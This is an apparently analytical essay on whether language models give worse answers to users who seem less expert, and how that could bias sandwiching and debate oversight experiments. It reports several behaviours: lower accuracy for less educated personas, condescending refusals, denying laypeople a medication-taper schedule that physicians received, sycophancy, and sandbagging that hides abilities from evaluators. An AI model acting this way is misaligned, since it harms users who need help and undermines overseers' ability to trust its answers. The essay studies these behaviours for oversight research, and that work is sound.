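# Do language models answer weak overseers worse? A possible confound in sandwiching and other non-expert oversight experiments

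## What is a sandwiching experiment, and what does it assume about the model?

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system reliably on tasks where the system knows or can do more than its supervisor. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes how the term's meaning shifted. In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues used it for the problem of making good use of limited human supervision during training. By 2022, the concern was that the system might outperform the people supervising it.

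The problem already matters in practice. Companies train chat assistants partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people score or rank a language model's outputs and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) warn that if those people cannot tell true outputs from false ones, the model learns to sound truthful whether or not it is. Such people are weak overseers, meaning people or models that lack the knowledge to check the supervised model's answers unaided.

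Sandwiching experiments test ways of helping non-experts supervise a model that is more capable than they are but less capable than the experts who check the result. Researchers measure how well the non-experts do with the model's help, and readers usually interpret the outcome as if the model would have given anyone the same answers, which may be wrong. Language models can infer things about the person writing to them, and in 2023 Michael and colleagues described reinforcing the opinions they infer as a known fault of assistants. If a model also answers differently when the person seems not to know the subject, a sandwiching experiment measures the combined effect of the oversight method and that difference. The distortion would matter because *Comprehension Audits* finds no documented case of a frontier AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production, so the case for them rests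 on theory and experiments.

### Cotra's proposal

Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching in 2021 as a way to study the supervision of systems that broadly exceed human ability before any existed. Even with such a system, people could not easily have told whether their supervision had worked. Cotra suggested picking a task on which an existing model does better than ordinary people and worse than specialists. The ordinary people are then in roughly the position everyone would be in with a much stronger model, and the specialists can still judge afterwards who was right.

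Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, developed the proposal into a research program and ran the first test of it. They illustrate the idea with an example from Cotra. GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, had absorbed far more medical research than any one clinician, but also much outdated research and amateur writing on medicine. The challenge is for people without medical training to get it to give only appropriate advice, without consulting clinicians or the medical literature. They might ask the same question in many ways and accept only the answers that the model gives consistently and supports with reasonable-sounding evidence. Bowman and colleagues do not expect this to work every time.

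The non-expert participants in a sandwiching experiment understand the task and want to do it well, but they lack some skill or knowledge they need to do it or to supervise a model doing it. The model has most or all of the knowledge but can't be relied on to apply it. The experts could supervise the model properly, and their supervision would produce the best result anyone could hope for. They take part only at the end of the cycle, when they judge the result. Until then, the non-experts may not use anything from the experts, including what the experts have already written.

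Bowman and colleagues call a system *capable* of a task if a small or moderate intervention, such as some further training or a few worked examples placed before the question, would make it perform well. They call it *misaligned* on the task if it is capable in this sense but performs poorly when someone simply asks. Whether a model counts as misaligned therefore depends partly on how it responds when simply asked, and the definition does not specify who is asking.

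A sandwiching experiment has two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts try different approaches until they are convinced that the model performs the task satisfactorily. The experts then compare the result with what a model does under their own careful supervision. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the oversight technique and repeat the inner loop until they can say whether any technique of that type is good enough and, if not, how often it fails and how harmful the failures are likely to be. They hope to find a technique that succeeds in the inner loop on the first attempt, because the outer loop would not be available for a model better than every expert.

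### Chat, consultancy and debate

An oversight protocol is a fixed procedure for supervising a model. In the simplest one, free chat, the participant asks the model whatever seems useful and then decides. Other protocols specify what the model argues for.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers before a judge who may know much less than either of them. The models take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information. The scheme relies on each model's incentive to expose the other's false claims, and it works to the extent that refuting a lie is easier than telling one.

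In consultancy, one model argues for one answer without an opponent, and the judge can question it. Michael and colleagues devised it as a baseline for debate, in what they call a variant of sandwiching. They assigned the consultant the wrong answer half of the time because they wanted a worst case of what RLHF can produce by accident. Their example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with what the user says or seems to want, at the expense of accuracy. The even split also keeps trust in the consultant from skewing the comparison with debate, since a judge who always believes the consultant will be right half the time and gains nothing by it.

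In open consultancy, the model chooses which answer to argue for. Roger argued for this version in a 2024 post, *Open consultancy*, on the grounds that if a consultant is trained to be as convincing as possible, even a scheming one does best by choosing the truth whenever the truth is easier to argue for than the falsehood. On this argument, the consultant's choice depends on what its judge finds convincing, so the same model could give a different judge a different answer even if nothing went wrong in training.

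These distinctions also apply outside experiments. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept an assistant's answer is already in something like a consultancy. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) likewise describes the free chat that Bowman and colleagues tested as similar to open consultancy. Kenton and colleagues used weaker language models instead of people to judge stronger ones, which made their experiments cheaper and faster. Much later work on debate and consultancy does the same, so the overseer in an oversight experiment need not be a person.

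### The first test

In the first sandwiching experiment, Bowman and colleagues simplified Cotra's design in two ways. Participants could talk to the model, but they could not inspect its workings or make lasting changes to it, by further training or otherwise. The experiment also replaced the experts with an existing answer key to multiple-choice questions, so no expert took part at test time.

The model was an assistant with 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which Anthropic had trained by RLHF to be helpful. Participants used it to answer questions from two datasets, MMLU and QuALITY. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions, largely from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. QuALITY consists of questions about long passages, typically stories of about 5,000 words that take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had five minutes per question,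 so they had to rely on the assistant, which was given the whole text.

Surge AI, a data-labeling company, supplied five participants for each task. Each person answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it. The researchers excluded one person per task from the results because that person, unaided, beat the model's best result on its own, and sandwiching requires participants who do worse than the model. The person excluded from MMLU scored 84% unaided, while the other four averaged 57%. The person excluded from QuALITY scored 89%, while the others averaged 49%. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that the exclusion creates a selection effect, since it makes cases where the assistant fails to help harder to observe. It also means the published averages are based on four people per task.

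Participants saw the question in one panel and a chat window in another. The interface did not pass the question or the answer options to the assistant, so participants had to paste them in, rephrase them or ask related questions. Conversations on MMLU averaged 10.9 turns and two uses of a reset button that cleared the assistant's memory. Many participants asked for facts and definitions before asking about the question as a whole. Some asked whether each answer option was true or false, resetting the assistant between options, to see whether it would contradict itself. On QuALITY, participants asked for quotations and looked them up in the story. They differed somewhat from ordinary users because the instructions warned them that the assistant makes mistakes and is reluctant to contradict itself, and suggested ways of getting around this reluctance.

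Participants learned the correct answer after submitting each of their own. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that this departs from the core of the sandwiching design, because it spares people one of the main difficulties of real oversight, knowing when a method has become reliable enough to use. The feedback does not seem to have taught participants much about the material. Their accuracy with the assistant rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the work, and because everyone did the assisted questions first, any learning would have reduced the assistant's measured benefit.

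| Condition | MMLU | QuALITY, five-minute limit |
|---|---|---|
| Participant without the model | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, plain exam-style prompt | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participant with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Participants with the model, confidence-weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Participants working with the model did better than either did alone, but fell well short of the experts. An oversight gain is the improvement credited to an oversight method over a stated baseline, so its size depends on the baseline chosen. Compared with participants working without help, the gain was 18.2 percentage points on MMLU and 28.2 on QuALITY. The model-alone baseline is the model's accuracy when researchers ask it the questions directly. Over that baseline, the gain was 18.2 points on MMLU and 17.6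 on QuALITY when the model was given the plain prompt, and just under 10 points on both when researchers used the best prompting method.

Ten points is not a large gain for samples of this size, and its exact value is uncertain. For one participant answering 100 questions at around 75% accuracy, the standard error is about four points, and averaging over four people who answered the same questions removes only part of that error. Still, some gain is well supported, because every participant whose results counted scored above 71% with the assistant on both tasks, which is higher than the model scored under any prompt.

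The assistant also made people more confident. Their average confidence on MMLU rose from 54% to 80%, a little above their accuracy, and when the weighted vote reached its maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. In one published conversation, a participant asked which style of leadership had got the most work out of people in a well-known 1939 experiment. The participant then put the options to the assistant as true-or-false questions in fresh conversations, as a careful overseer might. The assistant rejected the correct answer, the authoritarian style, with a confident and plausible account of the findings, and the participant chose the democratic style.

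### The assumption behind the comparison

If we credit participants with the difference between 57.2% and 75.4%, we assume that they were working with the model that scored 57.2%. In one sense they were, because the parameters were identical, but the model received quite different input. For the model-alone baseline, the researchers sent each question in a fixed format, with four lettered options and a cue for the answer, and recorded the letter the model gave the highest probability. The model wrote no explanation. Participants wrote their own messages and read paragraphs of text in reply. Their messages differed from the exam prompt in format, length and what they asked for, and may also have differed in what they revealed about the writer.

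In Bowman and colleagues' own baselines, the model's accuracy depended on how they asked the questions. On MMLU, it scored 57.2% with the plain prompt and 61.9% when the researchers put five solved questions before each new one. It scored 65.6% when it also reasoned step by step and a scoring model picked the best of 20 attempts. These scores differ by more than eight points without any human participant, so no single figure describes how well the model does alone. The experiment did not test whether accuracy also changes with the apparent identity of the person asking.

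The perceived overseer is the person the model infers from its input that it is answering, who may differ from the person actually there. If a cardiologist writes like a worried patient, the perceived overseer is a worried patient. Even the exam prompt, which involves no participant, may suggest an overseer, perhaps a teacher or a researcher running a benchmark. The perceived-overseer effect is the change in a model's answer to the same question when only the perceived overseer changes.

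The word "only" excludes differences that come from what the overseer writes. If a beginner leaves an important fact out of a question and gets a wrong answer, that is not a perceived-overseer effect, because an expert who left out the same fact would have gotten a wrong answer too. Nor is it one when a beginner asks for a definition where an expert would have asked for a derivation. Sycophancy is closer to a perceived-overseer effect. Participants found the assistant overly deferential at times. It accepted corrections readily, which was useful when the participant was right, but it also went along with misunderstandings. In these cases the assistant was deferring to what the participant said. This would be a perceived-overseer effect if the assistant deferred more or less readily to an apparent student than to an apparent professor who made the identical mistake.

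Bowman and colleagues had no condition in which the messages stayed the same and only their apparent author changed. Their results are therefore compatible with the apparent author having a large effect on the model's answers, a small one or none, and the gain over the model-alone baseline could be too high or too low as a result. The gain over unaided participants is safer as a description, since these people did answer more questions correctly with this assistant than without it. But it is uncertain how much of that improvement came from supervision, and whether the same supervision would produce it with a model that treats its users differently.

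The 2022 scores come from a model far weaker than those of 2026, so they are not an estimate of what people gain from a current assistant. The design is still in use, however. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) used it with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models had to write the requirements document for a website on behalf of a non-expert who wants a particular site but cannot specify it fully. The score was the share of the intended requirements that the finished document met. In the main comparison, over 37 test cases, another language model, DeepSeek-R1, played the non-expert.

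Their own protocol leads the user through a branching series of simple choices. With GPT-5 it scored 0.670, against 0.503 for free chat, which did worse than the 2022 result might suggest. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, free chat scored 0.359, while Google's coding tool, using the same model and only the user's opening request, scored 0.464. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 the corresponding figures were 0.565 and 0.597. In both comparisons, the model scored lower when it talked to a non-expert than when it worked alone. The coding tools differ from the chat set-up in more than the absence of a user, so these figures cannot show that the user's apparent inexperience caused the difference. But they make it harder to assume that the conversation has no effect on how much of the model's knowledge comes through. In the branching protocol, the user can also answer "don't know" to mark a question as beyond their understanding,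 and so tell the model directly what they cannot judge.

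## Do models give worse answers to people who seem less expert?

The first sandwiching experiment did not compare the model's answers when the same question appeared to come from different people. This comparison is easy to run without participants. Researchers put a persona prompt (a short self-description of the user) before a question and check whether changing the description changes the answer. Nobody supervises the model in such a test, so it isolates the perceived-overseer effect if the descriptions differ only in expertise. They usually differ in other ways too, which makes some of the most striking results hard to interpret.

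### Stated education and exam questions

Ethan Perez and colleagues reported the effect in 2023 and called it sandbagging, meaning that a model endorses misconceptions or gives wrong information when the user appears less educated. According to *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2026), Perez's team compared only "very educated" with "very uneducated" users, on a single dataset and with models that the public could not use. Perez's team also gave no score for the same questions without a description of the user.

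"Sandbagging" can also mean deliberately underperforming on a test. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026), for example, uses the word for small models that are instructed to do badly on exam questions. A model could give less educated users worse answers without trying to hide its abilities. A model that did hide its abilities from evaluators might treat all users alike, and persona tests would then miss it because they detect only differences between users.

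Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested three models that were current in 2024: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the much smaller Llama 3 8B. The questions were all multiple-choice, with 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. The researchers put a short biography before each question. They instructed the model to choose one of the answers, but didn't tell it whether to take the biography into account. They scored each reply as correct, incorrect or refused, ran everything four times, and also asked every question without a biography.

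In a 2024 version of their paper, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara print several of the user biographies in full. Dr. Sharon Williams is a neuroscientist from Boston with a Harvard PhD, who plays the violin and reads physics books. Jimmy, from a small town in Texas, "didn't get much schoolin'" and fixes old cars. Alexei comes from a Russian village and describes his fishing and his old car in broken English. With biographies like these, all three models scored lower on TruthfulQA for less educated users than with no biography, and Claude 3 Opus clearly did so on SciQ as well. But Jimmy and Dr. Williams differ in dialect, occupation, hobbies and sex as well as schooling, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of education.

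A further test comes closer. Poole-Dayan and colleagues wrote two pairs of biographies, one American and one Iranian. Within each pair, the hobbies and other details were identical and the wording very similar, and only the person's education differed. The models answered the following percentages of questions correctly:

| Model and dataset | No biography | American, more educated | American, less educated | Iranian, more educated | Iranian, less educated |
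|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 45.7 | 48.4 | 50.1 |

The paper's significance tests compare each biography with no biography. Comparing the two people in a pair is a better test of the perceived-overseer effect, since both introduce themselves. On SciQ, Claude 3 Opus scored 2.4 points lower for the less educated American than for the educated one, and 25.5 points lower for the less educated Iranian than for the educated one. The American difference is only about twice its standard error if we count each of the 1,000 questions once. The Iranian difference is far too large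 to be chance, but it depends on nationality and education together, because the score barely dropped for the educated Iranian.

GPT-4's scores differed by less than a point within both pairs on both datasets. Llama 3 scored 12 to 23 points lower on SciQ with each of these biographies than with no biography, even when the person described was educated, and it did better for the less educated American than for the educated one. Yet when the researchers gave it biographies based on those of real PhD students, it scored 89% to 91%, as high as with no biography. Something in the matched biographies lowered its scores, and education does not seem to have been the main cause.

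GPT-4 did lose accuracy with another set of biographies, which described six less educated people, a man and a woman each from the United States, Iran and China. It scored between 93.1% and 94.1% on SciQ for them, two to three points below its score without a biography, and showed no such drop for the PhD students. Claude 3 Opus scored about 92% for the Americans, 80% for the Iranians and 84% for the Chinese users, so its poor result for the less educated Iranian was not specific to one biography. However, these biographies were not matched with the students' in wording or detail, so they can't isolate the effect of education.

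Part of Claude's loss in accuracy comes from refusals, which are scored as incorrect answers. Over both datasets, Claude 3 Opus refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, against 3.6% with no biography. The other two models showed no such increase. Poole-Dayan and colleagues do not split the refusal rates by dataset or by individual biography, so we can only roughly estimate how much refusals lowered the scores. For the five less educated Iranian and Chinese biographies with exact published scores, Claude's average accuracy over the two datasets was about 11 points lower than with no biography. Refusals rose by about 7 points. If Claude would have answered all of those extra questions correctly, refusals account for roughly two-thirds of the loss and wrong answers for the rest. The estimate is imprecise because the refusal rate also covers other biographies, such as Alexei's.

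Claude answered less educated Americans less accurately, but it refused only 3.0% of their questions, slightly fewer than with no biography, so the drop in accuracy came from wrong answers. Wrong answers are more worrying for oversight than refusals, because a participant notices a refusal and can rephrase the question or look elsewhere, but may have no way of recognizing a wrong answer.

Some of the refusals cited the user's background. Claude told one user that a question was too technical for someone with the life they had described, although it answered the same question correctly for other users. It refused to tell a Russian villager which type of bomb releases more of its energy as heat, and suggested talking about fishing or folk music instead. The researchers read the refusals and judged 43.7% of Claude's replies to less educated users condescending, patronizing or mocking, compared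 with under 1% of its replies to educated users.

Other replies suggest that Claude misunderstood the task and played Jimmy instead of answering him. Asked about the amniotic egg, it wrote in a rural dialect that its own schooling had covered more practical things and that it knew more about car repair. A model that plays the user may get questions wrong because that user would, which has little to do with how it treats a weak overseer. The prompt makes this mistake easy because users often begin by telling a model what role to play. A sandwiching participant who only asks questions is less likely to cause it.

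### Novices with a reason to ask

Jimmy and Alexei give no reason for asking about amniotic eggs. *Who's Asking?* (Akpinar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared experts with less expert people who have an obvious reason to ask. For each question, the model under test wrote one-sentence personas at three levels of authority, meaning expertise in the subject. One question is where Jürgen Aschoff, a pioneer of research on biological rhythms, studied medicine. The low-authority user is a high school student preparing a science fair project on biological rhythms, and the high-authority user is a medical historian who has written several books on the field. Separate sets of personas varied the user's reading level and credulity.

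The detailed comparison covers three Claude models and five datasets. SimpleQA and TriviaQA contain questions with short factual answers, GPQA contains advanced science questions written by experts, and PubMedQA contains questions about biomedical research. In TabFact, the model judges whether a statement agrees with a table from Wikipedia. All the models received an instruction to be objective and accurate. This instruction reduced the influence of personas in a preliminary test, so the differences might be larger without it.

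The table below shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the most expert persona to the least expert. A positive number means the least expert persona received more correct answers, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference (p < 0.05).

| Dataset | Authority, Claude 3 Sonnet | Authority, Claude 3.5 Haiku | Authority, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Reading level, Claude 3 Sonnet | Reading level, Claude 3.5 Haiku | Reading level, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
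|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | +2.0* | +0.5 | +2.6 | −2.1* | +0.4 | −1.4 |
| TriviaQA | +2.0* | +1.1 | −0.1 | −1.0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| GPQA | −4.8* | −3.0 | +0.5 | −3.4 | +0.5 | −5.2* |
| PubMedQA | +4.6* | −2.1 | +1.4 | −9.8* | +0.6 | −1.1 |
| TabFact | −1.5 | +0.8 | +1.3 | −0.4 | −1.5 | −0.8 |

Users with low authority often got better answers. The student got better answers than the specialist on SimpleQA with all three models and on TriviaQA with two of them. The specialist got better answers on GPQA, the hardest of the datasets, but only with Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The authority columns are not mostly negative, which counts against the idea that models simply give weaker overseers worse answers.

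The results for reading level support the idea more strongly. Both Sonnet models were less accurate for the user with the lowest reading level on all five datasets, and Akpinar and colleagues observe that these models often gave such users wrong answers or pointed them to simpler material. But six of the seven significant differences in the table are for Claude 3 Sonnet, the oldest model. The two newer models together have one significant difference in 20 comparisons, which is the number expected by chance at this threshold. The 5.2-point drop for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA may be real, since the model's other four differences have the same sign, but it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

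The contrast with Claude 3 Opus's losses on SciQ may depend less on expertise than on whether the question suits the person. Akpinar and colleagues also paired questions with personas chosen at random from a large collection, so a professional swimmer might ask who invented the hovercraft. On PubMedQA, Claude 3 Sonnet scored 40.2% with no persona, 47.6% with one that fitted the question and 18.1% with a random one. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the scores were 53.2%, 55.0% and 44.1%. The random personas include many capable people, so these drops do not reflect low expertise.

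The researchers then examined 2,000 cases in which a random persona had changed whether the answer was right. In 868 of them, the model claimed not to know something that it had answered correctly without the persona. In 565, it remarked that the question did not match the person, and in 206 it refused to answer for that reason. Some replies were counted in more than one category. For example, the model told an orthodontist who asked which river flows through the Iron Gate, a gorge in Europe, that the question was outside its expertise in dentistry.

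The less educated users in Poole-Dayan and colleagues' study are also unlikely people to ask science exam questions. Matching the biographies does not remove this problem, because an exam question suits a person with a degree better than one without, even when both have the same hobbies. Part of the loss they measured could therefore come from users seeming out of place. A participant in a sandwiching experiment who asks for definitions and then works up to the question probably seems more like the science fair student. If so, the small and inconsistent differences for authority are a better guide to sandwiching experiments than the 25-point loss.

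Credulity made a much bigger difference than authority or reading level. On TriviaQA, Claude 3 Sonnet answered 78.3% of questions correctly for skeptical users but only 49.4% for credulous ones, whom it often lectured on critical thinking instead of answering. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not show this gap, answering 91.2% correctly for skeptical users and 92.3% for credulous ones.

The newer model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, still responded to these personas. Its accuracy on SimpleQA fell by about half with either one, from 31.5% with no persona to 16.0% for skeptical users and 14.5% for credulous ones. Credulity also differs from lack of expertise, although the personas mix them to some extent. For the question about Aschoff, the skeptic is a medical historian who demands primary sources, and the credulous user is a casual reader of Wikipedia. The loss for skeptical users might still matter for oversight,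 because Bowman and colleagues warned their participants that the assistant makes mistakes, and people given that warning may well sound skeptical.

### What newer models leave out

By 2026, researchers were also testing what models include in longer answers. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) put questions about quitting smoking to six models in April and May of that year: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3. They wrote twelve personas by combining four ages with three levels of self-described expertise. The 40-year-old novice is an office manager with no medical background who has smoked a pack a day for 15 years. The 40-year-old expert is a pulmonologist who knows the clinical literature but has smoked in secret for years.

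Each model answered four questions from each persona, five times each. A program searched the replies for seven kinds of fact, including nicotine replacement, prescription drugs, withdrawal symptoms and telephone quit lines. The researchers analyzed one question, about quitting during pregnancy, separately because the medical advice is different. They repeated the whole test with a system prompt that asked the models to give everyone the same core facts, and this narrowed many of the differences between personas.

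Without that prompt, five of the six models gave experts fewer facts than novices. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the widest gap, averaging 4.17 of the seven facts for novices and 2.74 for experts. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 4.42 and 3.44, and Grok 4.3 averaged 6.30 and 5.78. The gaps for the two Gemini models were about a half and a third of a fact. GPT-5.5 gave experts slightly more facts than novices, averaging 4.92 and 4.72 respectively.

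These numbers don't measure accuracy. A SciQ question has the same correct option whoever asks it, but a good answer to "How do I quit smoking?" depends on what the person already knows. A pulmonologist, for example, already knows about nicotine patches. According to *Clarify User Expertise* (2026), experts expect dense answers that begin with the conclusion and skip the basics. An answer that leaves out five of the seven facts may contain no errors and may even be better for an expert.

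An answer that gives an expert fewer facts may also be worse. In one reply to the pulmonologist, Claude Sonnet 4.6 discussed the shame that health workers who smoke often feel, and included only two of the seven kinds of fact. Yousefi and colleagues point out that a doctor may know that varenicline, a drug for quitting smoking, exists without ever having looked into taking it. Their program could not determine whether an omission was sensible. It counted a drug as mentioned even if the reply advised against it, and the researchers did not check the main scores against human readers. They considered whether experts might be getting the same content in fewer words, but the two Claude models' answers to experts were no longer than their answers to novices.

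The personas do not isolate expertise either. The office manager and the pulmonologist have different jobs and smoking histories, and the pulmonologist mentions a secret, which may have turned the reply toward shame. Claimed expertise also varies with age, from a teenage clinic volunteer to a retired pharmacist. Yousefi and colleagues therefore describe their results as differences between scenarios, not as effects of expertise alone.

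All six models were also more likely to refer novices than experts to a doctor or another authority. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 69% of its replies to novices and 26% of those to experts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 61% and 9%. The gap was smallest for GPT-5.5, at 14% and 3%. A reply could suggest seeing a doctor and still answer the question in full, but the higher referral rate for novices fits with evidence that models are more guarded with laypeople when the information could be dangerous.

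*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, on 22 pairs of medical cases. Each pair had one version from a patient and one from a physician. In one pair, someone who has taken the sedative alprazolam daily for three years has ten days of pills left and no doctor willing to prescribe more. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures. When the patient asked for a schedule to reduce the dose, Claude Opus 4.6 refused in all five replies, though it warned about seizures and suggested ways to get a prescription. When a psychiatrist asked on the patient's behalf, it provided a schedule in all five.

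Gringras listed the actions that a good answer to each case should include, and labeled those likely to conflict with a model's safety training. A detailed check covered eight of the pairs and five of the models, leaving out GPT-5.2 because it had returned many empty replies to physicians. The five models included 68.9% of the conflicting actions in replies to laypeople and 82.0% in replies to physicians, a gap of 13.1 points. For the other actions, the figures were 71.2% and 72.9%. Taken together, the models gave laypeople less help mainly on the actions likely to conflict with safety training.

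This comparison does not isolate the perceived overseer's influence, because the patient and physician versions differ in wording and in at least one clinical detail, and a psychiatrist who asks about a schedule will be there to supervise it. Gringras also selected cases that had triggered cautious behavior in at least four models during trials, so the gap is weak evidence about ordinary questions.

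The results are also uncertain because Claude Opus 4.6 graded the replies, including its own. On a scale of harmful omission from 0 to 4, it scored its own replies 0.65 points worse for laypeople than for physicians. An independent judge, Gemini 3 Flash, scored them only 0.06 points worse. By Gemini's scores, most of the overall gap came from Llama 4, the weakest model for both kinds of user. The alprazolam replies are still hard to dismiss, but it is unclear how often Claude Opus 4.6 gives laypeople worse answers.

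These results do not contradict the finding that experts received fewer facts about smoking, because a model can leave out basics when answering a doctor and sensitive instructions when answering a patient. The two omissions affect an oversight experiment differently, since an expert can usually supply the missing basics, while a layperson may not realize that anything is missing. Neither study included a question with a single correct answer, so we can't tell from them whether a layperson would have got more wrong answers.

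### From biographies to ordinary writing

People in sandwiching experiments do not usually tell the model that they have little schooling, so it has to infer their expertise, if it does so at all, from their vocabulary, questions and mistakes. A stated biography is a much stronger cue. It may also be a distorted one, because a model wrote many of the biographies and, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge, models tend to produce caricatures when they write as other people. However, a conversation of ten or more turns gives a model many small cues, and Yousefi and colleagues caution that a one-line persona is no substitute for what a model learns about someone over time. The biography results are therefore not necessarily an upper limit on the effect.

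Two studies from 2026 varied how users wrote without stating who they were. In *Prompt Privilege in Large Language Models*, Jin, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 rewrite medical exam questions in the style of a person with low literacy, an everyday user and a college-educated layperson, with instructions to preserve every clinical fact. GPT-5.4-mini then answered 82.4% of the questions correctly in the low-literacy style and scored less than a point higher in the other two. Its best score was 83.4%, for a version that kept the original question and added instructions to reason systematically. Only the difference between this version and the low-literacy style was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 1.9 points). The added instructions help in themselves, so this difference is not purely an effect of sounding less educated.

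In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) looked at fluency in English instead. They had a model translate Chinese users' requests for writing help into English of varying quality, and tested 34 open-weight models on 5,000 of the translations. They rated the requests on several aspects of fluency, each on a four-point scale. Each additional point on an aspect was associated with an increase of 0.04 to 0.14 points in the quality of the reply, on a five-point scale. Going from the worst rating to the best on one aspect would therefore correspond to an increase of at most about 0.4 points. That is noticeable, but another model judged the quality of the replies, and its rating of a text is weak evidence of factual accuracy.

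Style tests have their own weakness, because poor wording can make a question harder to understand. A vague question may get a worse answer even if the model has formed no view of the person. In the writing study, the clearest aspect of fluency was content, which includes how well the user develops an idea, and a less developed request gives a model less to work with. This could explain part of the small differences in both studies, which would make the part due to the perceived overseer even smaller.

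The typical participant in an oversight experiment is a non-expert with a sensible reason to ask. For these participants, the best available estimate is thus that seeming less expert changes factual accuracy by a few percentage points at most, and even the direction is uncertain. In the two newer Claude models that Akpinar and colleagues examined in detail, 19 of the 20 differences by authority and reading level were within about three points, and 10 of the 20 favored the less expert user. The estimate does not cover questions about dangerous subjects, where laypeople may be told much less, or people who seem out of place asking the question.

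Newer models seem less sensitive to who is asking, but most of the evidence comes from one company's models. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet, both from early 2024, lost the most accuracy, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost much less in most comparisons. GPT-4 lost hardly any in the matched test, though it is from the same generation as Claude 3, so the differences between developers may be as large as those between generations. The 2026 studies of stated expertise can't show whether the trend has continued, because they measured what models leave out, not how often they are wrong. An easy way to find out whether the accuracy gap has closed would be to give a frontier model of late 2026 the matched biographies, with a plausible reason for each person to ask.

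## Why would a model answer a weak overseer differently?

A perceived-overseer effect can occur only if the conversation gives the model some sign of how much the person knows and something makes the model's answers depend on that sign. Persona tests supply the sign directly, but in an oversight experiment the model usually has to infer how much the participant knows from what they write.

### Can a model tell how much the user knows?

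Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, tested whether the internal activations of LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chat model from Meta, contain information about the user. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the user's education level from those activations. GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat wrote the training conversations, with imaginary users at three levels of education: some schooling, high school, and college or beyond. On conversations held back from training, the best probe identified the user's level correctly 96% of the time.

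These imaginary users probably showed stronger signs of their education than real people do, because the researchers prompted two models to imitate users of each type. Yet GPT-4 could not determine a user's education from the same conversations unless the text stated it outright. Either the probe picked up cues that GPT-4 missed, or it learned how those two models write when they imitate less educated people.

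Chen and colleagues also tried the probes on 19 real users. After six turns, the probes were right 78% of the time, averaged over age, gender and education, and they improved as the conversations went on. But all 19 people had at least a college degree, so a program that called everyone college-educated would have been right about education every time. The result doesn't show whether the model would recognize a less educated person.

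The more useful experiment directly changed the model's representation of the user. The researchers shifted the activations toward "college and beyond" or "some schooling" and asked the same 30 questions under both settings. GPT-4 correctly matched the answers in every pair to the two education levels. The researchers had chosen questions whose answers might reasonably vary with education, so the perfect score doesn't show that accuracy changed. An example involving socioeconomic status comes closer to showing this. The chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but it claimed there were no direct flights after the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low.

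Education is only a rough guide to expertise on a given question. A physicist may know nothing about contract law, and a mechanic without a degree may know a lot about engines. *Clarify User Expertise* (Cao and Huang, August 2026) tested whether GPT-4o could judge a writer's expertise from a single question. GPT-4o was given questions from two exam datasets, five times each, and asked to place the writer on a five-level scale from novice to expert or to answer "unknown". With a direct prompt, it answered "unknown" 28% of the time on one dataset and 83% on the other. Its agreement with itself across runs was 41 and 31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

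No real person had written these questions to a chatbot, so "unknown" may have been the best answer. The test also measured consistency, not accuracy. It is still relevant to sandwiching, because a participant who pastes in only an exam question gives the model very little context.

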